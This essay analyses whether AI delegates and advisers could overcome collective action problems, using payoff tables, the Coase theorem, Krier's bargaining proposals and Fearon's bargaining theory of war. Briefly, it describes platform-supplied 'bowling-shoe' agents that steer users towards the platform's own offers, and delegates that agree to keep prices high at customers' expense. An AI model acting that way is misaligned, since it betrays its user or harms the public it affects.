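# Will advanced AI solve coordination problems, or will competitive pressure persist as capabilities spread?

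## The two claims and the terms they use

In a collective action problem, each party does best by acting for itself, though all would be better off if all held back or contributed. Overfishing, arms races and air pollution are the standard examples, and writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often add the race between the companies and states that develop it. People escape such problems through coordination, which means reaching and keeping an agreement that leaves the parties better off than acting separately. Writers disagree about whether AI will make coordination easier, and by how much.

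Some writers expect AI to solve most collective action problems. They think people miss mutually beneficial agreements because it is expensive to find the other parties, negotiate with them and enforce the deal. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. An AI delegate, a system that negotiates or acts for one person or organisation, could do the same work for almost nothing, many times a day. Once transaction costs fall far enough, these writers expect parties to make most of the deals worth making, and races to fade because the racers gain more by agreeing. Séb Krier's proposal that personal AI agents bargain on everyone's behalf is one version of this view.

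Other writers expect competition to continue. They think diffusion, the spread of a capability and its use from the first holders to others, will be gradual and follow the existing distribution of power. If everyone's negotiators, lawyers and engineers improve together, relative positions barely change. A party still loses wealth, security or influence if it holds back while its rivals do not, which is what competitive pressure means. The most pessimistic version of this view ends in gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many competitive steps, without AI ever seizing power.

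In its strongest form, which is also the most open to attack, the first claim holds that AI will bring all this about without deliberate institution-building. Ordinary use of capable assistants would be enough to produce the agreements. If governments instead negotiated a treaty, set up an inspectorate and gave the inspectors AI tools, most of the credit would go to the treaty-makers. *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tentatively proposed an early form of the idea. It suggested that language models could collect what people learn and pass it to whoever needs it, so that cooperation improves before any runaway growth in machine intelligence. One commenter replied that people have worked on coordination problems for a very long time, and that these may be the last to be solved, if they are solved at all. Neither the post nor the reply offered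 much evidence.

### Two developers and a six-month pause

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to pause for six months, and neither can force the other to pause. The numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, counting everything it cares about, including profit and the risk of an accident. Developer A's number comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
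| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A gets 1 more by racing in both cases, so its best choice doesn't depend on what B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells who each do better by informing on the other. The essay *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* describes nearly the same situation, in which two laboratories both prefer a joint slowdown, but one that slows alone loses market share, talent and influence, perhaps permanently.

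Promises alone do not help here, because A gains 1 by racing even if it is certain that B will pause. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would remove that gain, provided that the developers could not escape it. A pact with such a penalty would be a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it is impossible or would leave the party that breaks it worse off. The pact also needs verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. If the checks catch only half of violations, the penalty has to exceed 2.

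Repeated rounds can deter cheating as a penalty would. Suppose each developer pauses until the other races, and from then on always races. Steady pausing gives a developer 3 a round, while cheating gives 4 once and 1 a round afterwards. Pausing is then at least as good as cheating if the chance of a further round is at least one in three. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an undated essay on a personal site, act65 doubts that AI development offers further rounds. The essay argues that climate cooperation builds up over decades of small, reversible decisions, whereas in the most pessimistic models of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work that people do), whoever arrives first locks in the result. It adds that a rival's lead in capability is largely invisible, unlike a collapsing fishery. The objection is only as strong as the premise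 that the winner locks in the result. If being six months ahead brings only six months of extra sales, the developers will face the same choice again, and the arithmetic of repeated rounds applies.

Suppose instead that a developer that races alone gets 2 rather than 4, perhaps because it thinks an accident caused by haste would ruin it along with everyone else. A now does better by pausing if B pauses (3 against 2) and by racing if B races (1 against 0). This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, since neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to pause. If A puts that chance at *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A does better on average by pausing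 when *p* is above one half.

So AI that only told each side what the other intends could be enough in the stag hunt but would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. Which game real developers are in depends largely on how much they think a solo lead is worth, and someone could correct that belief. An AI adviser is a system that tells a person or organisation what is true and what would serve their interests, but leaves the decision to them. It might persuade a developer who values a solo lead at 4 that it is really worth 2. It might equally persuade a developer who assumed 2 that the true figure is 4.

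The same table illustrates the second claim. If AI makes both developers twice as productive, every number in the table doubles. Racing is then better by 2 instead of 1, so each developer still prefers to race. AI helps only if it changes the ranking of the outcomes or gives the parties a way to make binding commitments, and general growth in capability does not necessarily do either.

### The ancestor of both claims

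Both claims have roots in Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a blog essay named after a figure in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander uses "Moloch" to mean competitions that nobody can leave and whose results everybody dislikes. He gives fourteen examples, including arms races, sweatshops and bad statistics in science. In the severe cases, somebody finds that giving up a thing they value gives them an advantage, and their rivals must give it up too or fail. Their relative positions end up about the same, but they have all lost the thing they valued.

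His story of the fish farms shows the mechanism with a thousand parties instead of two. Each farm on a shared lake earns $1,000 a month and causes pollution that costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms run one, each clears $700. If one farm then disconnects its filter, it clears $999 while the rest drop to $699, and soon the others copy it. The pollution is an externality, a cost or benefit that an action imposes on people who had no say in it. The farm without a filter is free-riding, which means it shares the benefit without paying its part of the cost. A contract with a reliably enforced fine of $300 a month would keep the filters running, since cheating gains only $299. But somebody has to draft the contract, collect a thousand signatures, deal with any owner who refuses to sign until the others pay him off, and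 monitor a thousand outlets. These are transaction costs, and the first claim is that AI will shrink them.

Alexander lists four things that hold such competitions back. Resources may be plentiful enough that nobody has to fight for survival. Physical limits can make cruelty unprofitable, as when exhausted workers produce less. Some competitions reward serving people, because a firm needs customers and a politician needs votes. And people can coordinate, through governments but also through guilds, friendships and social codes. He expects technology to weaken the first three. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably only until robots can replace them. He is less gloomy about the fourth, since the internet helps people find one another, but he thinks coordination works only when the coordinating side has most of the force.

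He therefore hopes for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that would share human values and rule the whole universe as a "Gardener". AI delegates that made bargaining easier would leave many competing parties in place and help them agree, whereas the Gardener would suppress competition altogether. His hope also depends on one system pulling far ahead of all others. That requires a sudden capability jump, which is a large gain in capability that arrives faster than rivals can match it or institutions can adapt, and hence a long lead. A lead is how long one party has a capability before its rivals do. Alexander thought humanity would be in deep trouble if several systems rose together, and on that point he agrees with those who expect competitive pressure to persist.

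The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, identifies the Gardener with what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order coordinated enough to rule out destructive competition. Carlsmith worries about tyranny. Alexander himself wrote that central authority risks a Stalin and its absence risks every trap on his list, and Carlsmith thinks that by the end of Alexander's essay, Alexander has accepted a substantial risk of a Stalin. Alexander's comparison with monarchy is also weaker than he suggests. Actual monarchs depend on generals and officials and have to keep competing with rivals for their loyalty, whereas he treats a monarch as standing outside all competition.

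A different reply is that the traps are much rarer than the essay suggests. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the essay's fourteen examples one at a time. He points out that few employers pay only the minimum wage, and that local governments pass rules that businesses dislike all the time. Military budgets mostly settle at a modest share of the economy, low enough that the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. He adds that scientists exposed the bad statistics in their own fields. His follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, condenses the argument. Perfect competition would destroy everything of value, but plenty of value remains, so actual competition is imperfect.

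His list is quick and has no numbers, and a few entries are thin (he writes that farming "worked out in the end"). As a description of the present, it still seems to me the best corrective to pessimism, because it shows that people in supposed traps often escape without a Gardener.

The list helps correct the habit of treating every trap as inescapable. It is less useful for predicting the future. Alexander also thought that the present was unusually safe, and he expected technology to end that safety. Zvi concedes this for AGI and other very strong optimisers, and does not expect the usual escapes to work against them. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how alarmed to be in the meantime.

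### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about whether AI will "solve coordination" are often asking different questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

AI could make negotiation easier and checking better, which suggests that it can, at least sometimes, make an agreement possible where none was before. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of settling the Cuban Missile Crisis, because some incompatibilities between the parties have little to do with how well they bargain. The two developers could face one such difficulty if one form of pause gives A 3.5 and B 2.5, and another gives A 2.5 and B 3.5. Both developers would do better under either pause than in a race, but each may hold out for its favourite until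 the race has started. Carlsmith likewise treats how much coordination to expect by default from minds smarter than ours as an open empirical question.

Those with power may not want an agreement. The table assumes that both developers prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but a front-runner may not. If A expects 5.5 from an all-out race and B expects 0, a joint pause worth 6 in total still allows a deal, provided the two can divide that sum freely and A gets at least 5.5. If A expects more than 6, no deal can satisfy both and, strictly speaking, they have no collective action problem. States can reason in the same way. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has described political leaders who treat losing the AI race as an existential risk, and competition between the United States and China that brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill. Better information might change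 what leaders want, but Tom Davidson and the researchers who introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment disagree about whether it would.

A delegate that is aligned to a principal reliably does what the person or organisation it serves wants. It has no obligation to anyone else, so the agreement it reaches may not serve the public. The table shows payoffs only for the two developers and leaves out the public, which would bear much of the harm from an accident. A pause might happen to protect the public, but the same delegates could also use their skill at bargaining and checking to agree to keep prices high. The developers would then have solved their collective action problem at their customers' expense.

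## Bargaining theory and AI delegates

The hope that AI delegates will solve most collective action problems rests on an argument from 1960. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately, without regulation, if bargaining were cheap and easy. Other economists turned his examples into the Coase theorem. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives a modern version, in which voluntary bargaining produces an efficient outcome, meaning one that maximises the parties' total gains, if property rights are well defined and perfectly enforced, the parties have complete information, and negotiation costs nothing.

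Suppose a factory gains 100 from emissions that do 15 of damage to each of ten residents. The total damage of 150 exceeds the gain, so stopping the emissions is efficient. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least 150 for permission to pollute, which is more than it would gain. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents can pay it 12 each to stop. The factory then gets 120 instead of 100, and each resident loses 12 instead of 15. The emissions stop in both cases, and the law only determines who bears the cost of stopping them.

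Economists have never agreed on how important the Coase theorem is. Medema (2020) notes that some accept versions of the theorem that others consider demonstrably false. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) compared textbooks and found six that treat the theorem as a curiosity with little real-life value and eight that take a different view. AI delegates could plausibly reduce the cost of negotiating to almost nothing. It is much less obvious that they would settle who owns what, or get people to admit what a deal is worth to them.

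### Krier's proposal

Krier makes a detailed case for delegates in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has a delegate that knows their circumstances and can bargain with millions of others in a split second, over sums too small for a person to bother with.

One of Krier's examples is a delivery truck. A parent's delegate knows that the child has asthma, so it posts a high price for driving a diesel truck down the street. The truck's delegate compares the residents' total price with the cost of a detour. If the detour costs $3, the delegate will pay $2 for the truck to drive through, but not $4. In an emergency, the delegates can drop the price to zero or below to clear the road for a neighbour in labour. Unlike a ban, which would treat urgent and trivial trips alike, a price lets through the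 trips that are worth more than the harm they cause. To keep enforcement cheap, Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a third account holds the money until both sides have done their part.

This example suits delegates well because little money is at stake and the same transaction recurs all day. Trucks can also take another street if one is too expensive, which limits the price on any street.

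Krier extends the argument to larger groups. When a factory wants to increase its emissions, the delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a single price for the residents' consent. Krier calls such a coalition a digital union. He points out that a company can now pollute more easily in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, and he thinks easier organising would give poor residents some of the bargaining power they lack.

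When a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, any one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes that the homeowners pool their AI delegates in a voluntary club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every homeowner receives the same price. He argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly, because overstating their minimum does not raise their payment and may prevent the deal.

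Some owners might still name huge sums to block the building. To deter them, Krier proposes a tax modeled on the economist Arnold Harberger's, under which owners regularly pay a percentage of whatever value they claim. At 1% a year, an owner who claimed $10 million would pay $100,000 annually. Krier would also make any coalition that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose by the veto, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. Those tenants hardly know today what they are losing, but their delegates could calculate the loss and bill the coalition for it.

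### What the delegates themselves would cost

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues agree in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents may do much of the bargaining very cheaply. A delegate doesn't get tired or impatient, so it could start haggling in January 2026 over a holiday rental for summer 2027 while pursuing many others.

They also expect delegates to make better market rules practical, a gain beyond faster bargaining. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Few labour markets use it, because everyone would have to rank many options. A delegate could produce the ranking from a plain description of what its owner wants.

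But Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare open, because an action that becomes easy for one party can burden everyone else. If every job seeker's delegate sends hundreds of applications, employers have to sift through them all, and cover letters that take no effort stop showing who really wants the job. One remedy is to charge for the action, as the clean-air fee does for trucks. Cloudflare, which manages internet traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages.

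Shahidi and colleagues suggest that sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare as buyers' delegates get better at comparing them. Price differences between shops largely persisted after the internet made comparison easy, though many economists had expected them to disappear.

Verifying identity is a further difficulty for the digital union. If a factory is paying 10,000 residents for their consent, anyone who can register fifty false residents collects fifty payments. Shahidi and colleagues expect such fakes to become harder to detect once most online activity comes from AI agents. Digital identity schemes could help, but most need wide adoption to be of much use.

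The delegate may also be working for someone other than its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the user brings along from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform supplies and which may steer the user towards the platform's own offers. Krier replies that disloyal agents will lose their customers because switching will be almost effortless. But Rothschild argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* that large platforms can keep switching difficult, and so keep much of the gain, by restricting which agents may communicate inside their systems. Better models do not change that incentive, though rules that force platforms to admit outside agents might.

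Krier's answer is persuasive on the cost of bargaining itself. He grants that delegates shift some costs to computing, privacy protection and set-up, but a negotiation that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. The more serious objections would apply even if bargaining were free.

### Letting the neighbours pay

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a truly voluntary bargain must have two stages. People first decide whether to take part, and then only those who join bargain. Suppose the factory has the right to pollute and will stop for 100. Nobody can force the residents to contribute, so each decides whether to join a buyout group, and the members then split the bill equally.

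| Residents who join | Each member pays | Each member gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | no deal | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 14.29 | 0.71 | 15 |
| 8 | 12.50 | 2.50 | 15 |
| 9 | 11.11 | 3.89 | 15 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 | none left out |

If all ten join, each gains 5. But a member who drops out gains 15, since the other nine will still buy out the factory. Members of a group of nine or eight have the same incentive to leave. In a group of seven they don't, because the remaining six would pay at most 90 between them and the deal would collapse. A group of seven is therefore stable, and it achieves the efficient outcome.

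Every resident would rather be one of the three who stay out. If each expects the others to stay out, nobody gains by joining alone, so the outcome in which nobody joins is also stable. If all ten decide independently and with the same odds, joining and staying out are equally attractive only when each joins about 11% of the time. The group then reaches seven members about once in 44,000 tries. In all of these cases, the residents fully understand the situation.

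Dixit and Olson found a similar range in their own model, from full efficiency to extreme inefficiency. They also found that very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient result. In the table, a member of the group of seven gains only 0.71, so a joining cost of 1 would break up the group. Delegates can ease this part of the problem by lowering the cost of joining.

How much easier joining has to be depends on the size of the group. In a larger version of the example, 10,000 residents lose $15 each and the factory gains $100,000. The smallest group that can afford the buyout has 6,667 members, who would pay at most $100,005. That leaves them $5 to share, or less than a tenth of a cent each, which is worth less than a few seconds of anyone's attention.

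Delegates could instead sign a contract that takes effect only if all ten residents sign. A resident who refused would then lose the gain of 5 from signing, rather than gain 15. Krier remarks that a coalition of delegates solves the problem instantly, and such a contract is probably the best explanation of how it could. The contract works if the residents believe that the deal would fail with only nine signatures. Without a binding commitment they have no reason to believe this, since the nine would still gain 3.89 each by going ahead.

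Such contracts are fragile in large groups even when the commitment holds. If each of 10,000 delegates has a 99.9% chance of responding in time, all of them respond about once in 22,000 attempts. The contract therefore needs to tolerate some missing signatures, and a resident who knows this can withhold theirs and hope the contract still takes effect. Segal reached a comparable result in *Contracting with Externalities* for one party that makes offers to many others. Offers that depend on everyone's responses can achieve efficiency, but with enough noise and enough people, no single response matters much and the outcome is no longer efficient.

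Defenders of the Coase theorem can fairly object that it doesn't cover examples of this kind, because nobody can exclude free-riders from the clean air and so property rights are not well defined. Ellingsen and Paltseva answer with an example in which owners can exclude people. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the cost, each gains 8. If family A refuses to take part, family B does best to buy the poor cable and then sell A access for 10. Family A then gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by taking part, and family B gains 5.

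So A does better by refusing, even though both families know everything and bargaining is free. The loss is small if only one family refuses (a total gain of 15 instead of 16), but if both refuse, there is no cable. Ellingsen and Paltseva assume that a family which refuses to listen to offers cannot make an early offer of its own, and they admit that this is debatable.

People seem to do better than these models predict. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran the two-stage game in a laboratory. Their subjects fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly in larger groups. Letting them talk beforehand made little difference. AI delegates may not show the same generosity, since a delegate that pursues only its owner's gain might free-ride more reliably than the owner would. Dixit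 and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion. In this example, a local tax that made all ten residents pay 10 would work.

### Concealed valuations

Giving the residents a right to clean air stops free-riding, because the factory must then pay for everyone's consent, but it also gives each resident a reason to exaggerate the harm. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that hidden valuations can defeat bargaining even between two people. In their model, a seller and a buyer each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other, their valuations are independent, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. Under these conditions, no procedure can give both a reason to be honest, leave both free to walk away, run without outside money, and produce a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

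*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains the proof in terms of payments. A party has no reason to lie if it receives the whole gain from the trade, because its interest then matches the joint interest. For both parties to receive the whole gain, the buyer must pay only what the object is worth to the seller, and the seller must receive what it is worth to the buyer. If the object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.8 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8, so someone else must supply the remaining 0.5.

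Entry fees could cover the shortfall if everyone would pay them. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who values the object at 1 and a buyer who values it at 0 expect to gain nothing from trading, so they would refuse any fee. The organiser cannot charge only the others, since they could avoid the fee by reporting those valuations. Ausubel and colleagues show that every efficient procedure that gets the parties to report honestly gives them the same expected gains, apart from a fixed fee or bonus, so another such design would have the same shortfall.

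With these valuations, the average gain from making every worthwhile trade is 1/6. Under the best voluntary procedure, a trade happens only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by more than 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum. Nearly half of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

Simple haggling can already achieve this. Both sides write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the best equilibrium, a seller with valuation *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with valuation *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If *s* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they fail to trade, although both could have gained at a price of 0.5.

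Greater intelligence doesn't raise the 84%, because the proof already assumes that both parties calculate perfectly. Delegates might help people reach it, though. After seeing the two prices, the parties can often tell that they have missed a worthwhile trade, and will want to reopen the negotiation. If they expect to reopen it, they have less reason to make serious offers at the start. Software that is bound to walk away could avoid this problem.

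AI could also change the conditions the proof assumes. If both sides know that the buyer's lowest possible valuation is above the seller's highest, any fixed price in between works. Ausubel and colleagues add that efficient trade may be possible when the two valuations are correlated. A delegate might estimate the other side's valuation from its past behaviour, so that less is hidden and fewer deals fail. But a seller who knows exactly what the buyer would pay can charge almost that much. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect buyers' delegates to withhold some information, which brings the problem back. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. These could prove that a homeowner has a child with asthma, but they could hardly prove that the homeowner would accept 40 and not 60.

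His fuller answer is the pooled offer. Suppose a developer would pay up to 200 to build, nine homeowners would each accept 5, and a tenth would accept nothing below 30. Their combined minimum is 75, so the building should go ahead. If everyone gets the same price and it has to satisfy the tenth owner, the total is 300 and the developer won't build. If each owner gets what they ask for, the developer can afford their true minimums, but every owner has a reason to ask for more. The club therefore cannot always both encourage honesty and make the most of the gains from a deal.

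The Harberger-style tax is more effective against exaggeration, but only because owners cannot avoid it. An owner who could opt out would do so before paying $100,000 a year to keep a veto. The tax also falls on owners who honestly place a high value on their quiet street. Krier describes his clubs as voluntary, yet the parts of his scheme that deal best with hold-outs work only if someone has the power to collect.

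### Crowds in markets and crowds with vetoes

Adding more people can solve the problem of hidden valuations or make it far worse. In a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, a trader who exaggerates soon loses the deal to a rival. Ausubel and colleagues report that the loss from hidden valuations shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*², so ten times as many traders means about a hundredth of the loss. This helps in the truck example when there are many streets to choose from, and AI could extend the benefit by letting people find more trading partners.

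By contrast, larger groups can do worse when a decision needs everyone's consent. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision of this kind, in which only each person knows how much the change is worth to them. As the group grows, the probability that it makes an efficient change goes to zero. This can happen even when everybody knows that the change would be efficient.

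Suppose 10,000 residents are considering a park that costs $4,000, or 40 cents each. Its value to each resident is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1, so it is worth about $5,000 in total. The organisers would like to charge the keenest supporters more, but one person's answer hardly affects whether the park gets built, so those supporters understate its value to them in order to pay less. This leaves the organisers inclined towards an equal charge of 40 cents, which about 4,000 residents would refuse to pay because the park is worth less than that to them. Even with ten residents, the chance that all of them would agree to pay 40 cents is only 0.6%.

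This is a problem for the digital union. Krier is right that delegates could contact 10,000 people and add up their answers almost instantly, and that the time this takes is a real obstacle today. But speed doesn't make the answers honest. The town can build its park if a majority may impose the charge on everyone, but then some people pay 40 cents for a park worth 10 cents to them. Dropping unanimity is a political choice that people can already make without AI.

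Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, still treats private information as a serious obstacle to beneficial agreements, and lists patents, wages and international agreements among the things parties negotiate over. The two AI developers who might pause for six months could face the same problem. If each hides how much it expects to gain by racing, each has a reason to overstate what it would need in return for stopping.

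### Starting rights, wealth and the state

The Coase theorem implies that efficiency doesn't depend on whether the factory starts with a right to pollute or the residents start with a right to clean air. That changes if the residents are poor. Suppose there are ten residents, and each would demand 15 to put up with the emissions but has only 5 to spend. If the residents hold the right, the factory can't afford the 150 needed for their consent, and the emissions stop. If the factory holds it, the residents can raise only 50, which isn't enough to stop the emissions.

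Krier concedes the point, giving the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash. He adds that people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He would start from the rights established by centuries of court decisions and hand changes to democratic politics, which he hopes delegates will also improve. This is reasonable, but it leaves the most contested part of the bargain to the institutions that the bargaining was supposed to relieve.

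The way rights are allocated can also help when people conceal their valuations. If two people share an asset and either may end up buying the other out, neither knows whether to exaggerate its value or play it down. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, if valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two can always end their joint ownership efficiently as long as neither starts with more than about 79% of the asset. Efficient trade is not guaranteed when a sole owner faces a buyer. Lawmakers could use this result when they create new rights, even without clever delegates.

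Wealth also matters when people choose their delegates. Krier expects good delegates to become cheap, and compares them to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He would also give poorer people vouchers or computing credits, much as courts provide public defenders. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that if delegates perform better with more computing power, their price could rise with the stakes, in which case the comparison with phones might fail. They expect this advantage to level off eventually. Vouchers would equalise only the delegates, so a rich household could still outbid a poor one. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would therefore replace bidding with votes of equal weight, though somebody would still have to decide which matters go to a vote.

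Krier also gives the state several other roles. It defines property rights and enforces contracts, so a delivery company that refuses to pay its clean-air fee ends up in court. It protects people from violence, including from anyone who would release a pathogen and has no interest in bargaining. It also forbids some actions at any price, such as those that could cause a man-made pandemic. Krier calls the state in this role a "framework guarantor", and he acknowledges that no outside enforcer can hold those in power to their own promises. Two AI developers in the same country could sign a contract to pause and sue over a breach, but rival governments have no such court, and Krier suggests only that his approach might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states.

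## Commitment and verification between rivals

War is the best-studied case of rivals failing to agree where no court can enforce a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight at all, since war is costly and two states could always do better by agreeing to its likely result beforehand.

In his model, states A and B divide a territory of size 1. If they fight, the winner takes it all and each side pays a cost. With even odds and a cost of 0.1 to each side, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to either state. Each prefers any share above 0.4 to fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A's chance of winning were 80%, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, so unequal strength changes the terms but doesn't rule out a deal. The result assumes that neither state is risk-seeking and that they can divide the territory as they like.

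Fearon considers three reasons why states might still fail to reach such a deal. They may hide what they know, they may be unable to commit to the terms, or the stake may be impossible to divide.

### Secrets and bluffing

If both states believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from war, and no split can satisfy both. Fully rational states with the same information would reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces the disagreement to secrets. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own largely untested army. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat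 the attack.

States can also agree about the odds of winning and still fight. Suppose the odds are even and A's cost of war is 0.1, but A doesn't know whether B's cost is 0.05 or 0.3 and thinks both equally likely. B would accept a demand for 0.55 in either case, but a demand for 0.8 only if its cost were 0.3. By demanding 0.8, A gets 0.8 half the time and a war worth 0.4 the other half. That averages 0.6, so A does better with the larger demand despite the 50% chance of war. Asking B about its cost is useless, since B would claim the lower figure whether or not it was true. Mobilising troops would be more convincing, but it can itself start a war.

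Greater intelligence would probably reduce honest mistakes about military strength. Fearon suspects that leaders' limited ability to handle complexity may cause more disagreement about military strength than secrets do. If secrets mattered most, an opponent's firm stand should often make leaders less confident of victory, but he knew of no clear case. Better analysts on both sides could correct such overconfidence. They would help less with deliberate concealment, because each side would also get better at hiding things.

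### Deals that one side will later want to break

States that know everything about each other can still fail to agree if one of them is about to grow stronger. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 a year, and each year's yield counts for 90% as much as the previous year's, so that holding all of it forever is worth 10. War reduces each side's payoff by 1. A has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on.

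If A and B fight now, each expects 5 − 1 = 4, whereas a permanent equal split would give each 5. But next year A could expect 8 − 1 = 7 from a war, so it would no longer accept half. It could demand 90% of the territory, because B would expect only 2 − 1 = 1 from fighting, which is what the remaining 10% is worth. B can foresee this. Even if A gave B the whole territory for the first year, B would get 1 now and later income worth 0.9 today. That total of 1.9 is less than the 4 B expects from attacking at once, so B attacks. Fearon points out that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if A plans no attack.

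A large first-strike advantage can have the same effect. In the first example, suppose that attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. A and B then each need at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking, but there is only 1 to divide. Repeated rounds don't help if the loser of the first one disappears. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause wars by themselves, and more often shrink the range of workable deals, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

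*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to rivals developing advanced AI and treats commitment problems as the greater danger. Based on the numbers above, this seems right when one side expects to pull ahead soon and the other knows it.

Fearon mentions that the rising state could give away some of its new strength, a remedy that needs no court. European powers sometimes did this by letting rivals make compensating territorial gains. An AI leader could similarly hand over computer chips or share its models. This would work only if the recipient could use them independently, since a leader can cut off remote access at any time.

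Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing of his explanations. Two princes cannot both sit on the Spanish throne, but their backers could in principle alternate, pay each other off or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. If states A and B draw lots for the whole territory, however, the loser gets nothing by keeping its word and expects 0.4 from fighting. Without a way to bind the loser, the lottery fails for the same reason as the other deals.

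### Rulers and their future selves

The same difficulty arises inside a country when the ruler controls the courts. The economist Daron Acemoglu made this objection to what he called the political Coase theorem, the idea that politicians and citizens will reach efficient policies by bargaining.

In a hypothetical example, farmers can spend 20 on irrigation to raise their harvest from 20 to 100, and their ruler promises to take only 30% of it. If he keeps his promise, he gets 30 and the farmers keep 50 after their costs. But once the crop is in, he can take 90%, which would leave the farmers with a loss of 10. They expect this and don't irrigate, so the ruler ends up with 18 and the farmers with 2. If he could bind himself to the 30% rate, the farmers would irrigate and he would get 30 instead of 18.

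Krier calls this problem tricky and offers two countermeasures. When delegates record prices and payments publicly, theft and bribery become harder to hide and so politically riskier. Governments could also automate audits, dispute resolution and the monitoring of public spending, which would strengthen the institutions that restrain rulers. These measures should help where courts and voters already have some power, but the argument is much less convincing where a ruler can switch off the auditing software or ignore its findings. AI might even weaken the restraints on such a ruler if it could replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation he needs.

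*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which large improvements in people's ability to commit significantly raised their joint gains, but small ones did not. Subjects cooperated more than the paper's model predicted when commitment was weak, and less than it predicted when commitment was strong. Results from a laboratory game may not carry over to governments, but the result for small improvements gives some reason to doubt that a little extra transparency would help rivals much.

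### Programs that read each other

AI might help rivals make binding commitments without a court to enforce them, because software can sometimes show others how it will behave. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied players who each submit a computer program to act for them, with each program able to read the others' code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the basic idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

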